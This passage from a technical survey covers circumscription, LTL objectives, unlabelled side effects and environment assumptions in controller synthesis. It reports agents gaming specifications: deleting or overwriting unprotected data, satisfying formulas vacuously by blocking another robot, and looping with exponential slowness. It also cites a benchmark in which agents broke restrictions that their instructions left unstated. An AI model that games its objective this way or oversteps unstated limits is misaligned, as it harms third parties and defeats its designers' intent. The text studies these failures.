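If Robbie knows only that block A is on the table and that A and B are clear, circumscribing Ab lets us conclude that Robbie can move A onto B. If Robbie then learns that A is glued down, the conclusion no longer follows, and nobody has to rewrite the axiom for moving.

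McCarthy doubted that probabilities could do the same job. In 1980 he wrote that it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given a story about missionaries and cannibals, and that people think of the normal crossing before they consider strange possibilities, let alone how likely those are. In 1984 he noted that probabilities normally require a fixed space of all possibilities, whereas a designer who uses circumscription can add new cases without changing the old axioms. A designer could give every move a flat 1% chance of failing for any reason, but Robbie should be much more pessimistic after seeing the glue, and the flat 1% doesn't connect the failure to the glue.

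### How minimizing abnormality goes wrong

This method fails when one action causes an abnormality that blocks another. Thielscher credits the logician Vladimir Lifschitz with discovering the defect in 1987, and illustrates it with the potato example in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996). Someone tries to put a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. We would expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start, which involves one abnormality. But if the potato unaccountably fails to go in and the engine starts, that also involves only one abnormality, so circumscription does not favor either outcome.

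The version with Robbie shows how serious this problem is. Thielscher adds an action of gluing a block to the table, which requires that Robbie has glue, that the block is clear and on the table, and that nothing is abnormal about the block, the gripper or the glue. At the start, A is on the table, A and B are clear, Robbie has glue, and nothing suggests that anything is abnormal. Robbie should conclude that it can now move A onto B or glue A to the table, but that it can't move A after gluing it.

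There has to be at least one abnormality. If everything were normal, the gluing would succeed, and then A would be abnormal because it couldn't be moved. The trouble is that any one of four abnormalities is enough to satisfy the axioms:

| The only abnormality | Can Robbie move A now? | Can Robbie glue A now? | Can Robbie move A after trying to glue it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is immovable after the gluing | Yes | Yes | No |
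| A is immovable at the start | No | No | Yes |
| The gripper is broken at the start | No | No | Yes |
| The glue is unusable at the start | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first row makes sense. A model is a way the world could be that satisfies the axioms, and Thielscher calls the models in the other rows anomalous. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in all the minimal models, which are the ones where no abnormality could be dropped. None of the three columns is "yes" in every row, so Robbie can't rely on any of these actions, even though nothing is wrong.

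### The causal repair

Gluing A to the table explains why A can't be moved afterward, but nothing explains why the gripper would be broken at the start. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, had already used axioms about causal connections to handle both the qualification problem and the frame problem. Thielscher makes abnormality a fluent, so that actions can cause it, and changes what the program assumes away:

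1. By default, nothing is abnormal at the start.
2. By default, no abnormality appears or disappears later through outside causes.
3. Actions can cause abnormalities as indirect effects. For example, gluing a block to the table causes the block to be immovable.
4. An abnormality persists, like other fluents, until something removes it.

The program applies each default as long as it is consistent with the program's other information. In the example, nothing is abnormal at the start by default, so the gluing succeeds and makes A immovable. This doesn't conflict with any default, because the defaults exclude only abnormalities that Robbie's actions haven't caused. Thielscher proves that the program derives all three sensible conclusions.

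The repair depends on the causal laws for indirect effects, which link the glue to the immovable block. The repair also makes Robbie suitably cautious about uncertain effects. Suppose exposing the glue to air might dry it out. Robbie can assume the glue is usable before exposing it, but not afterward, because Robbie's action may have dried it out.

### When an action fails

Suppose Robbie tries to move block A onto B and can't. The program has to give up one of its default assumptions, so it concludes that either A is immovable or the gripper is broken. The designer can rank these explanations, and might put the broken gripper first because toy blocks are made to be moved.

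Glue and a broken gripper are strong qualifications, which make an action physically impossible. With a weak qualification, the agent can perform the action but doesn't get the usual result. For example, Robbie may pick up a slippery block, but it slips out of the gripper and lands on the table. In Thielscher's theory, strong qualifications go into the conditions for when an action is possible, and weak ones go into the description of its effects.

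Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, give the example of shooting a person who is wearing a bulletproof jacket. The victim survives, but the gun still makes a loud noise and uses up its cartridge. A program that treated the absence of a jacket as a precondition for shooting would fail to predict the noise.

Thielscher also allows for accidents, which are failures that don't normally recur. If Robbie drops a block once, it assumes an accident and tries again. If it drops the same block a second time, it concludes that the block can't be transported.

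All these explanations use abnormalities that the designer has named, even if only in general terms. An action may still fail after the agent has ruled out every cause it can represent. Thielscher calls such a failure "miraculous" and has the program assume that it won't happen, giving this assumption higher priority than the assumption that ordinary abnormalities won't occur. If a miraculous failure happens anyway, the program can represent it without identifying a cause. This at least keeps the program consistent when its language can't express the cause, a difficulty that Ginsberg and Smith set aside.

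### Preconditions that follow from state constraints

Some researchers use "qualification problem" for the narrower task of deriving unstated preconditions from state constraints. Ginsberg and Smith compute the result of an action and treat the action as blocked if the result violates certain constraints. For example, two blocks can't be in the same place, so Robbie can't move one block into another. An engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, so a car with a potato in its tailpipe won't start.

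The constraint alone doesn't determine whether the potato prevents the engine from starting or the engine starts and blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle would surely not prevent a launch. They therefore require the designer to indicate which constraints can block which actions.

Deriving preconditions from constraints saves work, but it doesn't solve the problem McCarthy described. Thielscher points out that preconditions derived this way are strict, meaning a correct plan must provably satisfy them, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions an agent can assume without proof. The derivation also needs a constraint to start from, so a program with no information about exhausts will not derive that a potato can block one.

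Treating every constraint as a limit on what is possible can also confuse prohibitions with facts. Kvarnström and Doherty discuss an example by Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter in which a robot paints blocks for an emperor who allows only one yellow block at a time. Lin and Reiter treat the action of painting a second block yellow as blocked. This works for planning, because the robot avoids the action either way. But if the robot did paint a second block, the program would wrongly predict that the block would not turn yellow. Kvarnström and Doherty argue that the action should succeed and that the robot would have broken the emperor's rule. A task specification should put the rule in the objective and use the action model to describe what the paint does.

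### Puzzles and life

The default solution lets an agent conclude that the boat will work and withdraw that conclusion if it learns about a leak. It doesn't list everything that could go wrong or guarantee that the boat will work. McCarthy wrote that circumscription seems to be "a rule of inference" in puzzles but is "a rule of conjecture" in life.

By convention, a puzzle contains only what it mentions or what follows from it and common knowledge, so the dunce is wrong to suggest a bridge. But if six real people came to a riverbank and asked how to cross, it would be reasonable to treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and check it.

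McCarthy gives another example of such a convention, in which a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly. But if the builder includes a top and the customer complains that it was a waste of money because his bird is a penguin, the builder wins, because the customer should have mentioned it. The convention would work even if most caged birds couldn't fly, though people would have to mention exceptions more often. Such a convention doesn't protect an agent that assumes its boat is sound, because the boat may leak regardless of what people agreed to leave unsaid.

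Circumscription also does not specify how much checking to do. A program could act on its conjecture immediately or first look for facts that would overturn it. In 1977, McCarthy called the question of when such a conjecture is plausible "completely unstudied". Thielscher reports that a programming system based on his theory has controlled robots, but he leaves open how an agent can avoid considering possible obstacles until something hints at one. Other researchers work around the qualification problem. *On Action Theory Change* (2014), for instance, notes that the problem is known to be difficult and does not assume it has been solved, so the preconditions that engineers state may be incomplete.

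An agent can withdraw a mistaken default only if it receives evidence against that default. Robbie stops assuming that its gripper works after observing that it could not move the block. If Robbie has no sensor to detect the failure, it will keep planning as if the block had moved.

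## What does an agent do about effects its goal never mentions?

Robbie's false belief about its gripper is a gap in its action model. To see what a gap in the objective does by itself, suppose an agent's action model predicts every effect of every action, however indirect, with the correct probability. If the agent maximizes the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, most of these predictions don't affect what it does.

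### Why the agent is indifferent

*SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to carry out LTL tasks, also counts a policy as optimal if it maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. The policy and the environment together determine a distribution over runs, which the labelling function turns into a distribution over traces, D_π. The probability of satisfying φ is the total probability that D_π gives to the traces that satisfy φ:

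$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi) = D_{\pi}\big(\{w : w \models \varphi\}\big)$$

The right-hand side depends on the runs only through their traces. Two policies with the same distribution over traces therefore have the same probability of satisfying φ, or any other formula built from the same propositions. This holds even if one of them burns down the building, as long as no label changes as a result. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, calls labels "the only channel" through which a formula can refer to what happens in the environment.

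An indifferent agent has no reason either to cause the harm or to avoid it. When several policies tie, the details of the algorithm determine which one it follows. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) give a harmless example from Pacman in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*. The formula requires the agent to eventually collect the food and always avoid the ghost. Their agent collects the food quickly and then stays close to the ghost without touching it. They explain that all policies that avoid the ghost are equally good, because they gave the agent no incentive to keep its distance.

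Unlabelled harms are a bigger problem when policies differ in their probability of satisfying the formula than when they tie. The agent prefers the policy with the higher probability, even if the difference is one in a million, however large the unlabelled harm. Adding a separate cost for the harm may not help. The method of Voloshin and colleagues minimizes cost only among the policies with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, so the cost can break a tie but can't outweigh a difference in probability.

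### The disk task with numbers

Weld and Etzioni's disk task shows how this plays out. Suppose the agent has to get disk use below 90%, and the only file large enough to matter is an archive of a research group's old data, which has no other copy. The agent has four options. The probabilities that each one gets disk use below 90% are invented, on the assumption that every additional step is one more thing that can fail:

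- delete the archive (0.99)
- move it to a scratch volume that the system wipes every night (0.98)
- copy it onto another team's only backup tape, overwriting what is there, and then delete the original (0.97)
- fetch a fresh tape, copy the archive onto it, and then delete the original (0.96)

The designer tries three formulas. The first is F low. The second adds the ban G ¬deleted_unbacked, where deleted_unbacked becomes true when the agent uses the delete command on a file that has no backup. The third replaces the ban with G archive_exists, where archive_exists is true as long as a readable copy of the archive exists somewhere.

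| Option | F low | F low ∧ G ¬deleted_unbacked | F low ∧ G archive_exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the archive | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Move it to the wiped volume | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Overwrite the other team's tape | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fetch a fresh tape | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The agent's choice | Delete | Move | Overwrite |

With F low, the agent deletes the archive. With the ban on deletion, it moves the archive to the scratch volume, where it is gone by morning. With G archive_exists, the archive survives, but the other team loses its backup. The agent makes the same choice even if that team's own disk has already failed and the tape holds the only copy of ten years of measurements, because 0.97 is still more than 0.96. It fetches a fresh tape only if the designer has thought to protect the other team's tape as well.

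### Clauses about actions and clauses about outcomes

The ban on deletion covers only one action, so the archive could still be lost in other ways. The designer could go on to ban moving files to the scratch volume, then reformatting the disk, then encrypting the archive and discarding the key. This reverses the classical ramification problem, because the designer has to identify all the actions that lead to one effect rather than all the effects of one action.

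The clause G archive_exists constrains an outcome, so it rules out every way of losing the archive, direct or indirect, including ways the designer never considered. The agent uses its action model to find them. If the model includes a causal law that the nightly wipe destroys everything on the scratch volume, the agent can infer that moving the archive there would violate the clause.

The outcome clause depends on the accuracy of the agent's predictions. As with the mistaken belief in a nightly backup, an agent that doesn't know about the nightly wipe would wrongly score the move at 0.98. An agent can obey a ban on deletion without predicting anything beyond the deletion itself, but such bans are often too broad. People rarely back up temporary files, so a ban on deleting files without a backup would also stop the agent from deleting those, even though that is the safest thing to do on most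 disks.

Other people's actions can also violate an outcome clause such as G archive_exists. If the research group decides to delete the archive, the agent has a reason to lock the file before they can. The designer presumably wanted an exception for the owners.

Writing clauses about outcomes makes the designer's list much shorter, because there are far fewer things worth protecting than ways to destroy them. But the agent still gives no weight to any outcome missing from the list, such as the loss of the other team's backup.

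### Four places where a harm can drop out

A harm can fail to affect the agent's score for four different reasons, and each needs a different repair.

The most basic problem is that no proposition represents the harm. In the disk task, no label changes when the agent overwrites the other team's tape, so no formula over the existing propositions can forbid it. The designer has to add a proposition, and perhaps a sensor or database query to determine when it is true.

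Sometimes a proposition exists but no clause of the goal uses it. Suppose the labels include tape_overwritten because another task needs it. The two tape options now produce different traces, but both traces still satisfy F low ∧ G archive_exists. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) makes a similar point about a robot that scratches a wall. The robot may observe the scratch without knowing it is undesirable, and so may not try to avoid making another.

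Some recent evidence shows what happens when a restriction goes unstated, though it concerns language models that follow instructions in English. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 48 computer tasks to 20 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. When the instructions stated the restrictions, such as which protected records to leave alone, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and complied with the restrictions in 98.7%. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, the agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but complied in 4.7%, so the completion rate alone would not have revealed the violations.

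The 4.7% figure probably makes the agents look more careless than they were. In the meeting-scheduling example, the full version describes one tool as exposing protected credentials and being unnecessary for the task. The version without restrictions calls the same tool the "complete validation packet for this task" and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens the packet is doing roughly what the instructions suggest. The experiment therefore shows that leaving out a restriction can have almost no effect on completion, but not how often agents would break an unstated restriction if the instructions didn't encourage it.

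In other cases the formula has the right clause, but the labelling function misses the harm. If the program that computes archive_exists only checks for a file with the right name, an empty file with that name makes the label true. Reward machines are small automata that read the labels and determine the agent's reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states that the labels must preserve enough information to determine that reward. But *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it unrealistic to assume a perfect labelling function, since robots' sensors are seldom perfect. That paper deals with noise, which an agent can average out to some extent. A consistent error, such as accepting an empty file, is worse because an agent that discovers it can rely on it every time.

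Finally, the effect may arrive after the task has ended. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses the task G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, in which an agent must reach a goal and always avoid cells with bombs. Its traces stop when the agent reaches the goal, so "always" covers only the steps up to then, and the paper notes that the formula could just as well be ¬bomb U goal.

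The same thing can happen in the disk example. If the run ends as soon as disk use falls below 90%, the nightly wipe happens after the last label is recorded. The archive existed at every step of the trace, so moving it to the scratch volume scores 0.98 again, and the agent prefers this to using either tape. Infinite traces don't help if a halted run repeats its last state, because the archive is still on the scratch volume in that state. The designer has to keep the run going until after the wipe or add a clause about where the archive may be when the run ends.

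### When the world breaks the clause by itself

Keeping the run going creates a new difficulty, because the 0.97 and 0.96 in the last column of the table assume that a tape lasts forever. If every tape instead has a 0.0001 chance of failing each day, some failure is certain over an infinite run. G archive_exists therefore has probability 0 under every policy, and so does F low ∧ G archive_exists. All policies are then optimal, including the one that deletes the archive immediately.

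The task of staying in a good state forever, from Littman and colleagues, has the same problem: the formula can't distinguish an action that keeps the agent there for a thousand years on average from one that does so for a minute. Their solution is a variant of LTL called geometric LTL, in which each requirement has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. Let μ be the chance that the requirement remains in force for another day, and q the chance that the archive survives another day. From their construction, the probability of satisfying "always archive_exists" in this weaker sense is

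$$\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu q}$$

With μ = 0.999, the requirement lasts for 1,000 days on average. Storage that loses the archive with probability 0.0001 per day scores about 0.91, and storage that loses it with probability 0.01 per day scores about 0.09. Ordinary LTL gives both 0. However, the agent again has little reason to prevent losses in the distant future.

The problem is more severe in reactive synthesis, where a program searches for a strategy guaranteed to satisfy the formula against every behavior of the environment that the model allows. A specification is realizable if such a strategy exists. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes the usual approach as all-or-nothing, because the program returns no strategy for a specification that isn't realizable. If the model allows a fire that destroys every copy, no strategy can guarantee G archive_exists, so the program doesn't offer a plan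 for cleaning up the disk either. The designer can restore realizability by assuming no fire will happen, but then has to decide what the agent should do if one does.

A clause about the agent's own actions avoids this problem, because the agent can always refrain from deleting files. Outcome clauses cover more of the ways a harm can happen, but the designer has to choose a time limit or an assumption about the environment to keep them usable.

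### Does temporal logic prevent specification gaming?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Some robotics papers respond by adopting temporal logic. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) states tasks in temporal logic because an agent can score well on a reward function without doing what the user intended. Policies that maximize hand-written rewards may also fail to satisfy the specification, so *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) computes the reward from the temporal logic formula, using a number called the robustness degree. A robustness above zero guarantees that the agent has satisfied the formula (*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, 2017).

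This is an advantage over tuning penalties by hand. But the guarantee connects the reward to the formula, and specification gaming can also exploit a gap between the formula and what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking often means optimizing the objective exactly as specified. It distinguishes flawed rewards from environments where designers left some constraints implicit, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Both problems remain when the objective is a formula.

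Voloshin and colleagues found a clear case in their own work in 2022. They wanted a robot to walk back and forth between a coffee room and an office forever, and wrote

$$GF(office \wedge XF\, coffee)$$

This formula requires the robot to be in the office infinitely often and to visit the coffee room after each office visit, but it doesn't limit how long a trip may take. Any policy that gives every available action a positive probability will eventually complete each trip, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. Voloshin and colleagues report that the policy from their method "may take exponential time to complete a single loop".

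This is because the method follows the most efficient behavior most of the time and adds a little randomness to keep the robot moving between the rooms. Suppose the most efficient behavior keeps the robot near the coffee room, and reaching the office takes five random steps in a row, each with probability 0.01. The robot then needs about ten billion attempts per trip, so it satisfies the formula while delivering almost no coffee.

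They suggest either putting time limits in the formula or adding a cost that favors quick trips. Both repairs are easy, but only after someone has noticed that the formula leaves out speed. In the later *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) deliberately make the length of each trip irrelevant, because counting it can lead an agent to choose a policy less likely to satisfy the formula. This is correct for an agent whose only objective is the formula as written.

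More recent work finds that an agent can even satisfy a clause without doing what the clause describes. Bacchiani uses FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, with the formula

$$F\,goal \wedge G\,\neg hole \wedge G(act \rightarrow F\,reset)$$

The last clause requires that whenever the agent enters a square labelled "act", it later visits one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits "act" and then "reset", and the other never visits "act", so it satisfies the clause trivially. Both satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same reward. To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether each path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, because the clause never required it to visit "reset".

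Avoiding "act" may be fine, or even better, depending on what the labels stand for. If the clause requires every alarm to lead to an inspection, an agent can satisfy it by inspecting whenever the alarm sounds or by disconnecting the alarm.

Bacchiani also proves a theorem about pairs of formulas in which every trace that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one. If a policy satisfies the stricter formula with certainty, it is optimal for both, at least when the agent's reward depends only on whether it satisfies the formula. Bacchiani uses this to criticize experiments that remove a clause, retrain the agent and compare its behavior, since any difference may come from how the algorithm breaks ties between optimal policies. Similarly, if the designer forgets a clause, the agent may still behave well because a well-behaved policy was among those that tied. That is weak evidence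 that the clause is unnecessary, since a different algorithm could settle on another of the tied policies.

Something similar can happen when a formal proof checker supplies the reward. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write specifications of what a program does, and rewards specifications that a verifier can prove. A specification that guarantees only "true" isn't worth proving, but the verifier can always prove it correctly, so it can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* gives such empty specifications a reward of zero because the model may otherwise learn to prefer them.

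### What optimization does to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an agent is unlikely to leave alone the things its goal doesn't mention when everything competes for the same resources. In the paper's model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how much of everything the world can contain at once. The human gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases whenever any of those does.

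Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the goal is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase one the goal includes. They note that this "may not even be suboptimal" for the human, because the gains may be worth more than the losses.

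One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. This leaves the designer worse off if the system started with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18, but better off if it started with 2 of everything, a total of 8.

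Their second theorem says when a loss is guaranteed. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good for the human is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- The minimum of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed objective of this kind eventually brings the human's utility down to any given level, with the required minimum depending on that level. The converse also holds: if the compactness condition fails, some incomplete objective can be optimized in a way that avoids the guaranteed loss. Compactness holds, for instance, when the attributes' contributions add up, each further unit of an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses, and every unit uses at least some fixed amount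 of resources.

The theorems don't apply directly to LTL because they assume that more of the mentioned attributes is always better. The formula F low is satisfied once disk use falls to 89%, and a further drop to 20% adds nothing. An agent that can satisfy its formula with certainty therefore has no reason to use more resources. But agents can rarely be certain, and one that maximizes its probability of success can often raise it a little by using more. For example, if new files might arrive while the agent is working, deleting twice as much makes it more likely that disk use will fall below 90%. The agent has a reason to keep taking from things its formula doesn't mention for as long as doing so improves its odds.

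### Are most side effects harmless?

Almost everything an agent does has effects that its goal doesn't mention, and nearly all of them are trivial. An agent that cleans up a disk also changes timestamps, adds lines to a log and slightly warms the room. If a designer forbade all such effects, the agent couldn't do anything. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that even undesirable side effects range from mild ones that people can largely ignore to failures that require taking the system out of service. They conjecture that many lie in between, such as an autonomous car splashing pedestrians when it drives through puddles at full speed.

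So the agent's indifference matters only if it chooses a harmful policy. If harm were unrelated to success and 1% of the available policies were harmful, the best one would be harmful about 1% of the time. But avoiding harm often takes extra time or steps. The car reaches its destination sooner if it doesn't slow down for puddles. In the disk example, each harmful option beats the fresh tape because it skips some of the work of protecting other people's data. When taking care makes success less likely, maximizing the probability of success favors careless policies, so the top-ranked policy can be harmful even if nearly all the others are not.

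Designers can also find the worst cases and add clauses for them. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that developers generally test for catastrophic failures before deployment, but that side effects that don't stop the agent from completing its task are harder to identify at design time. They attribute side effects to incomplete models of the environment, and list the ramification and qualification problems among the reasons models are incomplete. In the puddle example, though, the agent lacks the knowledge that splashing people is bad, rather than knowledge of where the water will land.

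## What goes wrong when a goal's assumptions and exceptions are incomplete?

The formulas for cleaning up a disk left out effects that people cared about. A formula can also leave out conditions, such as circumstances in which the agent can't reach its goal or nobody would want it to try. This is the qualification problem applied to the objective, since the designer can't list every condition that should change what the agent is supposed to do.

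Designers can write such conditions as environment assumptions or as exceptions within a clause. An environment assumption A turns the goal B into A → B, so the agent has to achieve B only if its surroundings behave as A describes. An exception limits a single clause, as in "never enter the ward unless the alarm is on". The specification goes wrong when the designer forgets a condition or when the agent can make a condition true or false itself.

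### Why goals need assumptions

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example that they simplified from a hardware specification. A controller receives two signals, req (a request) and cancel, and sends one, grant. It has two requirements:

$$G(req \rightarrow X F\, grant) \qquad\qquad G((cancel \vee grant) \rightarrow X \neg grant)$$

The controller must grant every request at some later step, and grant must be off in the step after either cancel or grant is on.

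No strategy can guarantee both, because someone could hold cancel on forever. Grant would then have to stay off forever, and the controller could never answer a request. The specification is therefore unrealizable.

The crudest repair is to assume that cancel never happens, written G ¬cancel. The specification is then realizable, but the resulting controller ignores the cancel signal. If someone presses cancel, the controller may still grant a request in the next step, which the second requirement was meant to prevent.

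Chatterjee and colleagues go through several better assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GF ¬cancel | Cancel is off infinitely often | Works, but restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | Cancel is off at the time of each request or later | Still unrealizable |
| G(req → XF ¬cancel) | Cancel is off at some step after each request | Works |
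| G(req → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | After each request, cancel is off at some step or the controller sends a grant | Works, and restricts the environment less |

The second assumption is not enough because, in each step, this controller chooses its output before it reads its inputs. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 with cancel off. If the controller grants it at step 1, the environment can make another request at step 1 with cancel off, then hold cancel on from step 2. The controller can't grant the new request at step 2 because it has just sent a grant, and cancel blocks the grant after that. If the controller instead waits at step 1, the environment can hold cancel on from that step, and the first request is never granted. The assumption is true in both cases, because cancel was off whenever a request arrived.

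A designer can't just ask for the weakest assumption that works, because there may not be a unique one. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a controller that must either keep its output on until signal 1 arrives or keep it off until signal 2 arrives. It is enough to assume that signal 1 will eventually arrive, because the controller can then keep its output on, and for the same reason it is enough to assume that signal 2 will. But assuming only that one of them will arrive is not enough, because the right output depends on which one it is. The formula doesn't determine which assumption to use, so the designer has to choose one by looking at the world.

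Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) note in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* that designers easily miss assumptions because they usually have only a rough model of the environment. Their program starts from a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to defeat every possible controller, and suggests assumptions that rule it out. It then adds one of them and tries again to build a controller.

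In one example, a controller must issue a valid grant infinitely often, but no grant is valid while a "clear" signal is on. The environment can defeat the controller by holding both the request and clear signals on forever. A program that searches for missing assumptions may propose that the request signal is off infinitely often. This rules out that counter-strategy, but the environment can still hold clear on while varying the requests, so the specification remains unrealizable.

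The search resembles adding preconditions for starting a car one at a time, except that it has a definite end, when the specification becomes realizable. But realizability doesn't show that the assumptions are true. If they contradict each other, every specification becomes trivially realizable, so the program has to discard contradictory candidates.

### What a correctness proof covers when an assumption fails

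A synthesized controller comes with a proof that it satisfies A → B whatever the environment does. But A → B is true whenever A is false, so once the environment violates A, the proof no longer guarantees any part of B, even parts unrelated to the violation.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates this with an arbiter, which controls two components' access to a shared communication channel on a chip. The arbiter must eventually grant each request, never grant access to both components at once, and never grant access while the channel is locked. The designer makes these requirements realizable by assuming that the channel is never locked. If someone locks it for even one step after deployment, the proof no longer rules out the arbiter giving both components access at once.

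Some synthesis tools limit the damage when an assumption fails. Many use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL whose assumptions and guarantees concern the first state, every step, or things that must happen infinitely often. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, explain that the GR(1) tool slugs interprets specifications strictly, so the controller must obey its every-step rules for as long as the environment satisfies the first-state and every-step assumptions. If a robot assumes that a door will open infinitely often and the door stays shut, the robot may give up on its goal but must still obey its prohibitions. This doesn't help the arbiter, because "the channel is never locked" is an every-step assumption.

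Georgescu and colleagues developed a program that weakens assumptions after detecting a violation. In one example, an arbiter grants access to a channel that can be locked. An earlier repair method had removed both the assumption about the lock and the rule against granting access to a locked channel, so the repaired arbiter could ignore the lock. A better repair would assume that the channel is unlocked infinitely often, which lets the arbiter wait for the lock to open and still meet all its original requirements. In their five case studies, they found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

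They also mention a repair that assumes the channel is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access:

$$G((grant_1 \vee grant_2) \rightarrow unlocked)$$

This repair can fail because the assumption is logically equivalent to the rule that the arbiter must not grant access to a locked channel. The same condition therefore appears on both sides of A → B. If the arbiter reads the lock before setting its output, it can grant access to the locked channel. This breaks the rule but also makes the assumption false, so the arbiter still satisfies A → B.

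### Assumptions the agent can break

If an agent can make the assumption A false, it can satisfy A → B vacuously, without achieving B. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require assumptions to be realizable for the environment, meaning that the environment can satisfy them whatever the system does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) lists "Be Correct" and "Cooperate" as separate aims. A correct system meets its guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions, and a cooperative one also allows or helps the environment to meet those assumptions where possible. According to the paper, traditional LTL synthesis aims only for correctness.

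Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show what this can lead to in a maze of six cells. Two robots move through it, one cell at a time at most, and can't enter an occupied cell. We are designing the controller for robot 1, while robot 2 is part of the environment:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper row | Goal of robot 1 | Passage | Goal of robot 2 |
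| Lower row | Goal and starting point of robot 2 | Passage | Goal and starting point of robot 1 |

Walls separate the two rows on the left and right, so the robots can change rows only in the middle. Robot 1 must visit both its goals infinitely often. It can't guarantee this if robot 2 might park in the middle forever, so the designer assumes that robot 2 also visits both its own goals infinitely often:

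$$GF\,r2_{lower\,left} \wedge GF\,r2_{upper\,right} \;\rightarrow\; GF\,r1_{upper\,left} \wedge GF\,r1_{lower\,right}$$

The designer has something like this in mind:

1. Robot 1 waits until robot 2 has gone through the middle to the upper row.
2. Robot 1 moves to the lower middle cell and waits for robot 2 to reach the upper right.
3. Robot 1 moves up and then left to its goal.
4. The robots return to the lower row in the same way.

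The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy when Majumdar and colleagues gave it the problem. Robot 1 waits until robot 2 has gone to the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. Robot 2 can never visit that cell again, which makes the assumption false and therefore satisfies robot 1's formula. If robot 2 doesn't move at the start, robot 1 stops in the lower middle cell instead and traps robot 2 in its corner. In both cases, robot 1 never reaches its upper goal.

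Robot 1's action model is complete here, with every cell, wall and possible move. The fault is in the objective, because blocking robot 2 counts as success.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call non-conflictingness. At every point in every run the strategy allows, the environment must still be able to satisfy its infinitely-often assumptions. With this requirement added, their algorithm finds the strategy described in the numbered list.

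No LTL formula can express this requirement, because it isn't a property of single traces. If robot 2 stands still forever, it may have been free to move or robot 1 may have blocked it, and the trace can be the same either way. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what else could have happened under the same strategy.

The new algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the standard one's, but it was roughly ten times slower in the maze experiments. In a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to find a strategy with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds to find a strategy with 5,799. The comparison slightly favors the standard algorithm, because its strategies blocked robot 2 in all of these mazes, and blocking is easy. When Majumdar and colleagues let robot 2 jump over robot 1 so that it couldn't be blocked, the standard algorithm's strategy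 for the 20-row maze needed 3,926 states and the new one's needed 6,000.

Non-conflictingness protects only the assumptions the designer wrote down. Majumdar and colleagues point out that robot 2 might need to return to the lower left to recharge before continuing to the upper right. The formula doesn't mention the battery, so robot 1 would wait in the lower middle cell, which leaves the way to the upper right open but blocks the way to the charger. Robot 2 can still reach its goals in the model, but the real robot is stuck.

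### A robot that stops trying

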